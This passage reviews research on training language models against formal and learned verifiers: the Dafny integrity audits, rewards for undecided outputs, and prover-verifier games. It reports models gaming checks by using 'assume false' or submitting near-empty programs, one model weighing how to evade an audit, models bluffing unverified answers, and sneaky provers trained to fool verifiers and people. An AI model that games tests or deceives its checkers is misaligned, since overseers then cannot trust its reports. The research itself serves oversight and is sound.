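A model can also get code accepted by assuming what it is supposed to prove. Dafny's `assume` command tells the verifier to take a statement as true. If a model writes `assume false`, the verifier can prove any claim about the code after it, because a contradiction implies everything. Dafny is still sound in the sense that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, but its acceptance is no evidence that the code is correct.

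Ma and colleagues run an integrity audit on every submission to block both methods. The first part extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, clause by clause. The model may change the layout or the order of independent clauses, but the submission fails if it weakens, strengthens, adds or removes a clause. The second part searches for commands that let the verifier skip a proof, such as assumptions and unproved axioms. It ignores any already in the task.

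The score for a submission starts with Ω. The environment adds 2 if the verifier accepts the program and both checks pass. It subtracts 1 if the specification has changed and 3 if the proof check fails. The model gets −1.5 if it never submits anything, because otherwise it might learn to stop trying on hard tasks. This produces the following order:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Accepted program with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
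| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Accepted program with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Program that fails the proof check | −2 or less |

The audit was needed in practice. One model submitted an almost empty program, which Dafny accepted because there was nothing left to prove, and the audit reduced its score to −0.6. Another model was given a specification that no program could meet. The specification required a whole number whose square lies strictly between *x* and *y* whenever *y* − *x* is more than 2, but no whole number has a square between 4 and 8. The model added `assume false` and Dafny accepted the program, but it scored −3. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

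Early in training on DafnyBench, between 10 and 45 percent of submissions failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. For the largest model, the rate fell to almost zero. But that figure counts only what the audit caught. Ma and colleagues point out that the proof check is only as good as its list of forbidden commands. A program that used a trick missing from the list would count as a success.

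The audit also can't help if the original specification is too weak, because a model can exploit the weakness without changing the specification. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models on Dafny problems, and the share of programs the verifier accepted rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent. Some of that gain came from programs that met a weak specification without solving the intended problem. When Tan removed the vulnerable problems and let the model revise its work over several turns, the share rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. Because both the problems and the training had changed, the two results don't show how much of the first gain came from solving the intended problems.

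Ma and colleagues always give the model a specification. Their method has not been tested with the model writing the specification from a user's request.

### What the partial credit achieved

The researchers trained several Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The model makes eight attempts at each task, with up to 20 turns per attempt, and training favours the attempts that score above the average of the eight. They also trained a copy on annotation repair alone and used it as a proof specialist during code generation. The specialist rewrites the annotations in each submission, and the model keeps whichever version scores higher.

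The table gives the share of DafnyBench tasks, none of them used in training, on which the 35-billion-parameter model succeeded:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised training on existing proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Supervised training to imitate finished solutions made the model worse at both tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that finished proofs don't teach a model what to do when its own proof fails.

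In code generation, training with partial credit produced 116 accepted programs out of 124, compared with 88 for the pass-or-fail reward. The specialist accounted for a small part of this gain, since partial credit produced 110 without it. In annotation repair, the two rewards differed by only two programs out of 129. The researchers say the gap in code generation arose because a model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward when all its attempts at a task fail. This doesn't explain why partial credit helped so little in annotation repair, where the untrained model's success rate was almost the same as in code generation.

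The scores are also somewhat optimistic because, for every method, the researchers tested the model repeatedly during training and reported its best result on the test tasks. This should affect the scores more than it affects the comparison between methods.

Training only on Dafny also raised the model's success rate on HumanEval problems in another language, Verus, from 17.2 to 36.6 percent. But larger models are better at writing proofs even without this training. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.6 percent on the same DafnyBench code generation tasks, only slightly above the trained model, and 95.4 percent on annotation repair, compared with the trained model's 76.7 percent.

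These are all acceptance rates, so we can't tell from them whether training made the model choose programs that are easier to verify or just made it better at annotating the programs it would have written anyway. We also can't tell how many of the programs the verifier didn't accept were correct.

### Fixing real software

Ma and colleagues also trained the model on SWE-Proof, which is based on 500 real issues in Python projects. Each issue comes with a formal specification of how the software should behave after the fix. The model writes a small Python program with that behaviour and proves it correct using a verifier called Nagini. Training raised the success rate from 56.3 to 100 percent on the 109 issues set aside for testing.

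Annotation repair was much harder on these programs. The 35-billion-parameter model rose from 3.1 to 68.8 percent, but none of the smaller models exceeded 3.4 percent. Partial credit therefore seems to help only if the model can already make some progress.

The small program that Nagini checks is separate from the project's own code, so the researchers added a task in which the model also had to write a patch for the project. They judged the patch with the project's tests, which the model could not see. The number of issues the model resolved rose from 65 to 79 out of 109 (59.6 to 72.5 percent).

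It is unclear how much the proofs contributed to this. The model's reward also depended on how many tests its patch passed, and the researchers report no comparison with a model trained on the tests alone. Without the proof specialist, the rate started at 62.4 percent, peaked at 68.8 and ended at 63.3, with no clear upward trend. The specialist may therefore have helped, but the best rates with and without it differ by only four issues, which is within the margin of error.

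Nagini also never checked the patches, so the only evidence that they work comes from the tests.

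## How should training treat outputs the verifier cannot decide?

Scoring undecided outputs as failures discourages some correct work, but rewarding them may teach the model to give answers that nobody can check. In the experiments so far, the safest approach was to reward only answers with a valid certificate. This works if the model can already find certificates for most of its right answers.

### Eight attempts at one task

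Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model attempt a task several times, then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Training makes an attempt more likely if this difference, called the advantage, is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for one specification. The verifier accepts three, abstains on two correct ones, and does not accept three wrong ones. If each accepted program gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average reward is 3/8.

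| Programs | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 accepted | 1 | +0.625 | +0.375 |
| 2 correct but undecided | 0 | −0.375 | +0.375 |
| 3 wrong | 0 | −0.375 | −0.625 |

Training penalizes the two undecided programs as much as the wrong ones. Correct programs still have a higher mean advantage, at 0.225 compared with −0.375 for wrong ones. The gap is 0.6, whereas it would be 1 with a complete verifier.

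*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, gives the general rule that random errors shrink the gap in expected reward between correct and incorrect programs to 1 minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections. A sound verifier has no wrong acceptances, so the gap equals the share of correct programs it accepts. Random abstentions would therefore slow learning without reversing it.

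In practice, abstentions depend on features of the programs. If the two undecided programs only lack a loop invariant, training teaches the model to write invariants, which is what the overseer wants. But if they are undecided because they use a faster algorithm that is hard to prove correct, the same reward teaches the model to avoid that algorithm. If the verifier accepts none of the eight programs, every advantage is zero, even if several programs were correct.

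### How much harm wrong rejections do

Most of the measurements come from mathematics, where a simple program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. Although these checkers are not formal verifiers, they too mostly err by failing to accept right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99 percent of the answers the checkers accept are right, but that the checkers reject an average of 7 to 14 percent of right answers in mathematics and far more in general science.

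*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that one such checker had rejected and found that 38.5 percent were correct. The checker had usually rejected these because of differences in wording, formatting or notation. During training, it wrongly rejected about 20 percent of all attempts. Early on, it found no correct attempt for half of the problems, when only 35 percent actually had none. The model therefore learned nothing from about 15 percent of the problems only because the checker had rejected its correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's final score was 51.8 with these errors and 54.5 when the researchers corrected them.

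In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums using a checker designed to reject certain correct answers. When it rejected correct answers that used a common way of marking up equations, the models stopped using that markup and reached about the same accuracy as models trained with an accurate checker, but later. When it rejected correct answers in English, one model switched to Chinese. A model can therefore learn a style the checker accepts with little loss of accuracy, but human reviewers may find that style harder to read. Rejecting every answer in one subject did lasting harm because no change of style could earn a reward there.

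Wrong acceptances can do much more damage. In one of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like Python code with an arbitrary number as its output. Its final accuracy was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under an accurate checker. A trainer who counted every undecided output as correct would risk the same result.

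### Ways to avoid punishing correct work

One remedy is to train only on accepted programs, as Wilf and colleagues did instead of using GRPO. In the example, the model would imitate one of the three accepted programs and ignore the other seven. This doesn't directly penalize the undecided programs, although making one program more likely leaves less probability for the rest. But the model learns nothing from its wrong programs, even those the verifier has refuted with counterexamples.

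If the verifier can accept, refute or abstain, training can keep the comparison and leave out only the undecided programs. If it refutes all three wrong programs, the remaining six have an average reward of 0.5, so accepted programs get +0.5 and refuted ones get −0.5. If it abstains on the wrong programs as well, only the three accepted ones remain, and the model learns nothing because they all have the same reward.

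Few studies have directly tested how training should treat outputs the verifier cannot decide. The closest evidence concerns answers cut off by a length limit, which trainers also have no good way to score. Gupta and Joshi cite research in which leaving these answers out of training helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

Xu and colleagues instead had a small language model re-check the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6 percent. They also note that nobody has reported how often the second checker accepts wrong answers. Another drawback, for an overseer who wants checkable outputs, is that training does not reward the model for writing an answer in a form the first checker accepts if the second checker rescues it anyway.

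Trainers can also estimate how often the verifier rejects correct answers and adjust the updates to compensate. In one test in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the checker rejected certain formats, and this correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected, which is rarely true of a formal verifier.

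### Paying something for an undecided output

A three-valued reward assigns 1 to an accepted output, 0 to a refuted one and some value *u* to an undecided one. If the verifier refutes the three wrong programs in the example and *u* is 0.5, the average reward is (3 + 2 × 0.5)/8 = 0.5. The undecided programs then have an advantage of zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages them.

The same balance exists for any group. Let *a* be the share of programs the verifier accepts and *f* the share it refutes. The average reward is *a* + (1 − *a* − *f*)*u*, which equals *u* when

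*u* = *a* / (*a* + *f*)

If *u* is higher than this threshold, training encourages undecided outputs. But the threshold changes from task to task. On a harder task, where the verifier accepts one program, refutes five and abstains on two, it is 1/6. A reward of 0.5 for undecided programs would teach the model to write programs that the verifier can't decide, including wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by giving partial credit for proof obligations, because an undecided program then gets more credit only as it gets closer to a proof.

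The model itself can also abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for "I don't know". An answer that is right with probability *p* gets an average reward of 2*p* − 1. The smaller model, Granite 2B, was right 46.8 percent of the time, so its average reward for answering was about −0.06.

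| Payment for "I don't know" | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen 4B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 41% |

As expected from the arithmetic, Granite mostly answered when the reward for abstaining was −0.25 and mostly abstained when it was 0. Qwen's accuracy was 67.5 percent, so its average reward for answering was 0.35, slightly more than the highest reward for abstaining. At that highest reward, its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent of the total, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5 to 48 percent. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

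With the reward alone, Granite never learned to abstain on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, it produced "I don't know" on only 0.03 percent of them, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce.

### When a sure payment teaches bluffing

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) work out when rewarding an unverifiable answer ruins training. In their main example, a model labels a Python function CORRECT or BUGGY. If it answers BUGGY, it must also supply an input on which the function fails, and it receives a reward of *r* if this counterexample is valid and nothing otherwise. If it answers CORRECT, it receives a reward of *b* whether or not the answer is true, because tests can't show that a program has no bugs.

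On a buggy program, CORRECT is a bluff that always pays. BUGGY pays only if the model finds a valid counterexample, which it does with probability *p*. Suppose that *k* of the *n* answers in a group are bluffs. The expected average reward is

*m* = (*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*) / *n*

Subtracting this from what each kind of answer earns gives the expected advantages:

- bluff: *b* − *m* = ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)(*b* − *pr*)
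- attempt at a counterexample: *pr* − *m* = (*k*/*n*)(*pr* − *b*)

In any group that contains both attempts and bluffs, training favours the attempts if *pr* is greater than *b*. This is Chow's rule with the roles reversed, since the bluff now gets the guaranteed reward.

One of their models, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, started with *p* = 0.735. With *b* = 0.3, the threshold for *r* is 0.3/0.735, or about 0.41. At *r* = 0.51, an honest attempt earns 0.375 on average and a bluff earns 0.3, so *pr*/*b* is 1.25 and training should favor honest attempts. In a group with four of each, the attempts have an expected advantage of about +0.037 and the bluffs about −0.037.

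When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model at this ratio, it almost completely stopped reporting bugs within 20 steps. It began to recover only much later.

### Why honesty falls first

The simple threshold leaves out the correct programs, which made up half of the training set. On those, CORRECT is the right answer, and training the model to give it there also makes it more likely on buggy programs. With this effect included, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

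*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *sW*<sub>*o*</sub>*c* / (*W*<sub>*t*</sub>*b*)

If *h* is the probability that the model calls a given program buggy, that program has the weight *h*(1 − *h*). The weight is largest when the model gives each verdict half of the time, and zero when it always gives the same one. The other symbols are:

- *W*<sub>*t*</sub> and *W*<sub>*o*</sub>, the total weights of the buggy and the correct programs
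- *p̃*, the model's success rate at finding counterexamples, averaged with these weights
- *c*, how much less BUGGY earns than CORRECT on a correct program, which in this task is *b*
- *s*, how strongly training on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, relative to training on another buggy program

For the Qwen coder, *W*<sub>*o*</sub>/*W*<sub>*t*</sub> was 1.04 and *s* was 0.89, so κ was about 0.92. The weighted success rate *p̃* was 0.67. Honesty therefore rises from the start only if *r*/*b* is above 1.92/0.67, or about 2.9. With *b* = 0.3, *r* must be above 0.86, more than twice the simple threshold. On the original scale, *pr*/*b* has to be about 2.1.

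As the model comes to answer CORRECT consistently for correct programs, *W*<sub>*o*</sub> shrinks and κ falls towards zero. The simple threshold then applies, with the model's current success rate as *p*. Between the two thresholds, honesty falls and later recovers, provided the model still attempts some counterexamples.

The influence also runs the other way. If *r* is too high, training on buggy programs makes the model call correct programs buggy as well. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this would begin at a *pr*/*b* of about 2.2. The results for the Qwen coder fit both predictions:

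| *r* | *pr*/*b* | Buggy programs called buggy, lowest point | Buggy programs called buggy, final | Correct programs called correct, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 1.25 | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2 | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 3, the model found most of the bugs but also mislabeled 55 percent of correct programs as buggy. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, did much the same, mislabeling 48 percent of correct programs. So a larger reward for verified answers helps only up to a point. Each result comes from a single run, and no run tested ratios between 2 and 3.

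In another run at 1.25, they trained the coder on buggy programs alone, which makes κ zero. The early fall disappeared, and the model called every buggy program buggy by step 20. By step 30 it called every correct program buggy too.

### Learning fast enough to stay honest

Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on Datalog, a simple logic language. The model's task is to determine whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. A yes can be certified with a proof, and a no with a closure, which is a list of everything that follows from the facts and rules. The reward was 1 for a valid proof and *r* for a valid closure. To imitate code, they also gave a reward of 0.6 for answering yes without a valid proof.

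On the easier of two versions of the task, a 3-billion-parameter model started with *p* = 0.77. At *pr*/*b* ratios of 0.8 and below, it stopped giving the honest verdict on goals that don't follow. At ratios of 1.07 and above, it ended at least 94 percent honest. At a ratio of 0.95, just below the threshold, honesty fell to between 6 and 48 percent in four runs and then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent.

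The model recovered because it got better at writing closures. Its success rate rose to about 0.87, which brought the ratio above 1 before its attempts had died out. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that gave the honest verdict a reward of *r* with probability 0.77. The average reward was the same at the start, but better closures did not increase it. They compared nine pairs of runs below the threshold, across both versions of the task. Five of the runs with the checker ended at least 60 percent honest, while all nine with the lottery collapsed, meaning that they ended at most 20 percent honest.

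The collapsed models could still tell the two kinds of goal apart. A simple classifier, fitted to the easier-task model's internal activity before training, ranked goals that follow above goals that don't at least 92 percent of the time after the collapse.

They also tested a reward scheme that allowed abstaining on grade-school mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. The model was right 70.1 percent of the time, so answering and abstaining had the same expected reward at a threshold of λ = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. At four times this threshold, the model abstained on at least 99 percent of problems, including every one it had reliably solved before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94 percent, because its accuracy had improved enough to make answering worthwhile.

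Across these tasks, no run with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed. But the models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the training was short. The researchers also left out the step in standard GRPO that divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. They calculate that including it would have lowered the threshold on the easier Datalog task to *r* = *b*, but they did not test this.

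### Generous pay, then a cut

Because the threshold depends on the model's current success rate, a trainer can start with a high *r* and lower it once the model has improved. Lowering *r* should be safe if *pr*/*b* is still above 1 with the new *p*.

On the easier Datalog task, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3. They then cut the reward so that the original model would have had a ratio of 0.95. Because the trained model succeeded more often, its ratio was 1.06, and it stayed between 89 and 99 percent honest for another 100 steps. On the harder task, they first rewarded only valid certificates, which raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77, and then switched to a less generous reward. In three runs, the model never fell below 67 percent honest. Models trained on the less generous reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent honest and ended between 20 and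 47 percent.

This schedule could help a trainer who has to give some reward for undecided outputs. The evidence is limited because all the runs on each task started from a single model trained with generous rewards.

### Paying only for certificates

The first stage on the harder task produced the most encouraging result for an overseer. The model received a reward of 1 for either verdict with a valid certificate, and 0 otherwise. In all the Datalog runs with this reward, models stayed between 90 and 99.5 percent honest. A bluff earned nothing, so even a small chance of finding a valid certificate gave a higher expected reward.

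This is the same reward as in the eight-program example, and it still lowers the probability of a correct verdict whose certificate fails. That did little harm here because every Datalog goal has either a proof or a closure, and the models could already write valid closures at least two-thirds of the time. On tasks where certificates are rare, most groups would contain no accepted answer and the model would learn very little.

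In the code task, only the BUGGY answer had a certificate. A formal verifier could provide one for correct programs by accepting a proof that the program meets its specification. Training would then not need to reward unproved claims. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment this way, and it would work only if the model could write such proofs.

For some true-or-false questions, the right answer is "unknown" because the available facts don't settle the matter. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic problems with the answers true, false and unknown. For each problem, the model argues separately for all three answers and then chooses one. It has to support "true" and "false" with Lean proofs, but "unknown" needs no proof.

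The final answer earns a reward if it is right. Each of the three arguments also earns its own reward, which has up to three parts:

- whether the argument reaches the right conclusion about its own answer
- whether Lean accepts the proof, for "true" and "false" only
- whether the argument agrees with the final answer and, for "true" and "false", with the result of the proof

If the right answer is "true" and the model gives that answer but its proof fails, it earns the first part of the reward and loses the other two. Training can therefore distinguish a right judgement with a bad proof from a wrong judgement. Chen and colleagues also stress that two failed proofs don't show that the answer is "unknown", since a better prover might have succeeded.

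Here the trainer has the right answers and rewards "unknown" only when it is correct, so answering "unknown" doesn't guarantee a reward as Bottman and Oblomkov's bluff does. But the "unknown" labels are less certain than the others, because those examples needed only a valid translation into Lean to enter the training set, while examples labelled "true" or "false" needed an accepted Lean proof.

Rewarding the arguments separately raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 92.7 to 93.7 percent. Letting the model repair failed proofs when answering brought it to 96.5 percent. The first gain is small, considering that training with random rewards reached 91.9 percent. The accuracies also combine all three answers, so they would not show whether a model answered "unknown" too often when a proof existed.

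## Can a learned verifier do the job where no formal one exists?

Rewarding only valid certificates requires a checker that can recognise them, and many outputs have no such checker. For example, a written solution to a school mathematics problem mixes arithmetic with claims about what the question means, and no formal verifier can decide whether the prose makes sense. An overseer can instead train a second, usually smaller, model to judge the solution. In one experiment, training against such a learned verifier also made solutions easier for people to check. But researchers can only test a learned verifier against the attacks they think of, so it is not sound in the sense used so far.

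### Training a prover and a verifier together

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed training the producer, which they call the prover, together with its verifier. The prover sees a yes-or-no problem and sends a message about it. The verifier, a weaker network, reads the message and answers. If *x* is the problem, *z* the message, *y* the right answer and *p* the probability that the verifier gives to an answer, training minimises these losses:

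- for the verifier, −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)
- for the prover, −log *p*(yes | *x*, *z*)

The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes. Their incentives therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

In one test, the networks had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign. The verifier could see only the part of the image that the prover's message pointed to. Although nobody had told the networks to use locations as certificates, after training the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of whatever looked most like one. The verifier accepted the real blue pluses and rejected the lookalikes.

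The researchers also trained a verifier with a prover that always helped it. Then they froze both verifiers and searched for messages that would make them answer yes. The verifier from the game still rejected at least about 99 percent of false claims, while the other accepted all of them. A verifier trained with a prover that always helps doesn't need to use the image, because the message can be a code for yes.

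### Why the verifier moves first

The game works only if the networks commit to their strategies in the right order. Suppose the prover commits first, and half of the images contain a blue plus. The prover then does best by sending noise, because the verifier can do no better than give yes a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If its messages instead reveal which images contain the plus, the verifier learns to answer no on the others with near certainty, and the prover's loss on those grows without limit.

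If the verifier commits first, it can choose to accept only when it finds a blue plus at the stated location. The prover then does best by pointing to a real one whenever it can. The verifier also has to commit before it sees the particular problem. Otherwise its strategy could be the right answer to that problem, and it would never learn to check anything.

Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier commits first in this way, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the verification is complete and sound. Verification is complete if some prover can convince the verifier whenever the correct answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it of a yes when the correct answer is no. At equilibrium, the prover's strategy is its best response to the verifier's, and the verifier can't do better by changing strategy, given how the prover would respond. If the verification were not complete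 and sound, the verifier could do better by switching to a strategy that made it so.

This argument assumes that the verifier network can carry out such a strategy, which a small network may not be able to do on a hard task. The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach the equilibrium. Working out the prover's best response at every step takes too much computation, so the researchers updated the two networks in turn and tested the result with attacks. They warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

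### Grade-school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI adapted the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The prover writes a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, and the verifier scores it. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

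The same prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. As the sneaky prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. Each round of training has two steps:

1. The researchers train a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
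2. They train a fresh copy of the prover in both roles against this verifier.

The sneaky prover's successful tricks therefore become training examples for the next verifier. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a word problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The multiplication is now correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

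The reward puts convincing the verifier ahead of being correct. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions that score 3 and 1 above the average and 1 and 3 below it.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +3 | +3 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −3 | −1 |

The third solution is correct but unconvincing, and it gets the same penalty as the wrong ones. This closely resembles training that counts an undecided program as a failure. The penalty pushes the prover to write solutions the verifier can follow.

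Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the prover's role first, so that any correct solution from the helpful prover scored higher than any incorrect one. This worked less well. The helpful and sneaky provers kept distinct styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise their styles instead of checking the mathematics.

### Can people check the solutions?

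The researchers asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. They had almost 16,000 judgements after excluding four people who did no better than chance.

For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

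People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they judged those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also helped people.

The test covered one fairly easy kind of problem, and people with more time might have done better with the unintelligible solutions. The researchers also had to leave out about a third of the problems in each round because a prover's solutions to them were all correct or all incorrect.

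The sneaky prover's mistakes also seemed to become harder for people to find. This result comes from a pilot study with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it. If the result holds, an organisation that trains a verifier this way also ends up with a model good at deceiving reviewers that it has to keep secure.

The verifier must also be the right size relative to the prover. Training worked with verifiers that had used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover trained with it wrote solutions that were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself,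 though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved about 60 percent of problems, compared with 80 percent for the one trained only for correctness. OpenAI describes this as keeping half of the gain in accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

More recent models also show some tension between accuracy and legibility. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models progressively longer portions of correct reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th for how helpful its reasoning was to weaker models. However, the overall correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was only −0.39, and Kimi-K2-Thinking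 did well on both, ranking first for helpfulness and third for accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the tax arises partly because the prover uses the same text to work out an answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee (2026) therefore split these tasks between two models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it.

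The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while the sneaky one is given the right answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee prove that this game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps every answer and the verification is complete and sound. Their definition of completeness requires the verifier to accept the translation only when the solver was right, so the theorem holds even if the solver makes mistakes.

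They tested the method on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover, trained much as Kirchner and colleagues did | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so it was bound to be about as accurate as the solver. Its solutions also needed to become easier to check, and the evidence for that is weaker. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured. But Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people. They also used small, old models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion for the verifier.

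The single prover may also have scored low because, as Kim and Lee point out, it had no chance to reason privately before writing its proof. If that was the main problem, letting one model think before writing a proof might remove much of the tax without a separate translator.

The solver still got 43 percent of the problems wrong, and a faithful translation of a wrong solution ends in the same wrong answer. An overseer using this system relies on the verifier to catch those errors.

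### Learned and formal soundness

Kirchner and colleagues tested how well their verifiers caught wrong solutions by training new sneaky provers against them with three different rewards, one of them simply for a high score. After the first round of the game, none of these attacks beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kept beating a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until a later round.

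A longer or different kind of attack might still have beaten the larger verifier. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover, even among models of the same kind. A formal proof of soundness covers all of them, including provers nobody has built yet. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on checking model outputs either uses the checks for training or assumes the checker makes no mistakes.

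A low average error rate is weak protection against a model trained against the verifier. Suppose a learned verifier accepts only one in a thousand of the wrong solutions that the model ordinarily writes. If the accepted ones share some feature, such as a confident but irrelevant calculation, training can teach the model to include it every time. The verifier may then accept most of the model's wrong solutions, although the verifier has not changed.

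Learned verifiers don't remove the need for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues used a program to check every final answer in training against a known correct one. Their method can help when an overseer has answers for the training problems but not for the problems the model will face later. Where nobody has reliable answers, the overseer has to hope that what the verifier learned on other tasks carries over. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether it does.

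### Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

Training only the prover avoids the problem of learned soundness. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) use a hand-written verifier with a proof of soundness. The model gives an answer and responds to a series of questions from the verifier, which then accepts or rejects. They call a model self-proving if it can usually convince the verifier that its answers are correct.

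A simple case is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 42 and 30, the model answers 6 and adds that 6 = 3 × 30 − 2 × 42. The verifier doesn't need to ask any questions. It only checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. Any number that divides both 42 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

A verifier that asks the prover random questions can check some claims that have no known short certificate, such as the claim that a particular graph cannot be coloured with three colours. The probability that it accepts a wrong answer is at most a small number *s*, called the soundness error. This limit holds for every input and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power that knows exactly how the verifier works. The verifier can reduce the risk by repeating the conversation with new random questions.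 If *s* is 1 percent, a wrong answer passes twice with a probability of at most 0.01 percent. By contrast, running a learned verifier twice on the same solution usually gives the same score.

The guarantee about the model holds only on average. If the verifier accepts a share β of the model's answers on typical inputs, at least β − *s* of all its answers on those inputs are correct. With β at 90 percent and *s* at 1 percent, at least 89 percent are correct. On unusual inputs the model may fail to prove many of its answers, so the verifier accepts fewer of them, but the limit on wrong acceptances still holds.

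Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that ended in acceptance. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it interacts with a simulated verifier and learns only from the conversations that the verifier accepts. The second method has nothing to learn from if the verifier accepts nothing, so they suggest starting with transcript learning.

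A trainer can sometimes produce transcripts by working backwards. Suppose the model must supply a large prime *p* together with the factors of *p* − 1, which some cryptographic systems need. Factoring a large number is hard, but the trainer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 is 43, which is prime.

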